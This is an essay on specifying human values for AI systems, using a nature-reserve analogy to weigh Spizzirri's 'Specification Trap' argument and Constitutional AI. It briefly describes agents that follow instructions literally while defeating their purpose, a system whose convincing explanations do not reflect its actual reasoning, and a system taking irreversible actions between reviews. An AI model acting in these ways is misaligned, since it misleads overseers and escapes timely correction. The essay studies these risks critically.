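*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes users' instructions to AI agents as an incomplete version of what they intend. The instructions omit some requirements, as well as alternatives that people considered and rejected, and why they rejected them. An agent can therefore follow an instruction exactly and still defeat its purpose. The reserve's managers could reduce this gap by writing: "Protect animals because they can suffer, and native plants because we want them to survive here. We considered protecting microbes for their own sake and decided against it."

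From this text, a language model could infer that it may disinfect a trough and vaccinate the deer, but should not sterilise the hillside, because the oaks need the soil bacteria. If new evidence showed that snails suffer, the model could extend protection to them without an amendment to the text.

In Constitutional AI, a method for training language models, developers write a set of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers according to them. The developers then train the model on the revised answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains why they should act in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles.

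Reasons are also made of words that someone has to apply. "Suffer" clearly applies to a deer with a broken leg, but it is unclear whether it applies to a robot made of frog cells. It is also unclear whether "native" applies to a fern that reaches the reserve by itself as the climate warms. Reasons can also conflict. If the deer eat the last seedlings of a rare native plant, the managers' text gives a reason to protect both the deer and the plant but no way to choose between them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) similarly argues that telling a model to be helpful and harmless names a conflict without resolving it.

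The managers could test how much their text leaves open to interpretation by giving it to several language models and comparing the models' decisions about a hundred doubtful cases. Disagreement would show which sentences need more work, but agreement would be less conclusive because models that learned from similar writing might share a reading that the managers would reject.

### Whether any encoded value can be enough

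Spizzirri argues that better labels, questions and texts can't completely solve the problem. The argument covers every method that represents human values in a formal object, such as a reward function, a set of principles or a learned model of preferences, and then trains a system to follow it. Spizzirri accepts that these methods make systems safer and more useful, but claims they can't by themselves keep a system faithful to the same commitments as it gains new abilities, meets new situations and acts more independently.

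The argument combines three older philosophical problems. The **is–ought gap**, which goes back to David Hume, is that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. The record of a ranger choosing one plan over another looks the same whether the choice expressed a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. **Value pluralism**, which Spizzirri takes from Isaiah Berlin, holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome correctly. The **extended frame problem** is that a powerful system changes the world in ways that make its instructions outdated.

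Spizzirri's examples of this last problem closely resemble ontological drift. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decisions. "Transparency" could now mean either clarity or faithfulness, and the training didn't distinguish them because nobody needed the distinction at the time. More ratings may not help, because raters can't reliably tell a faithful explanation from a merely convincing one.

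Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Learning values from choices requires the choices to point in one direction, and under pluralism they don't. Weighing plural values requires a reason for the weights, and facts about choices can't supply one. Any solution also requires the concepts to stay the same while the system changes the world. Updating the system regularly only produces what Spizzirri calls a moving trap, since each new version has the same weaknesses as the last.

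The is–ought gap is less of an obstacle in the reserve than this suggests, because the managers can decide that the system should do what they meant, and what they meant about bacteria is a question of fact. The system doesn't need to deduce from their behaviour what deserves protection. The gap does explain why their answer might be morally wrong, as it was if they were mistaken to exclude wasps, but people who act without an AI system face the same risk.

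Pluralism also makes decisions hard for everyone. Spizzirri considers a system that keeps several values separate and rules out only the options that are worse on all of them. To choose among the remaining options, Spizzirri argues, the system must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person would not be practical for every decision. A ranger choosing between the deer and the rare plant has to make the same kind of choice. Although the argument shows that no choice will honour every value fully, a system may still be able to choose acceptably, particularly if it leaves the most serious conflicts to people.

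The extended frame problem is the hardest of the three to answer, because earlier feedback can't contain distinctions that nobody had yet drawn. The damage depends on how fast the system acts and whether its mistakes can be undone. If the managers review the guidance every month and the system can do nothing irreversible in between, they may lose a few newts because of an outdated category. If the system can sterilise the hillside in an afternoon, the next review will come too late. A rule that needs regular amendment can still work, as Britain's list of protected animals does, though Spizzirri is right that the updating never ends.

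The claim that the three problems trap every solution is also weak because each remedy needs the others to be complete only if the aim is a complete specification. Spizzirri concedes that partly specifying processes and constraints, and revising them over time, may work in practice. One example would be a reserve where the system asks about viruses, leaves soil treatment to rangers and receives new guidance every month.

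Spizzirri makes this concession in support of a different approach, in which a system develops its values through interaction, much as children do. On this view, a system should respond to moral reasons, not only produce the behaviour that training rewarded. The distinction is useful because a system that started to protect snails because they suffer would be easier to trust than one that had memorised a list. But Spizzirri doesn't show that training on examples and principles can never produce a system that responds to moral reasons. It is also unclear why interaction would avoid the is–ought gap, since a child or a machine that learns by interacting also observes only facts.

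Spizzirri acknowledges that values that develop this way might diverge from human ones and would be at least as hard to check as specified values. Spizzirri still considers these risks manageable because researchers can study and measure them, but the same is true of the failures of specified systems. A system that had formed its own idea of a living organism by working beside rangers for years would still have to classify the first virus it found, and the rangers would have no written guidance to check its answer against.
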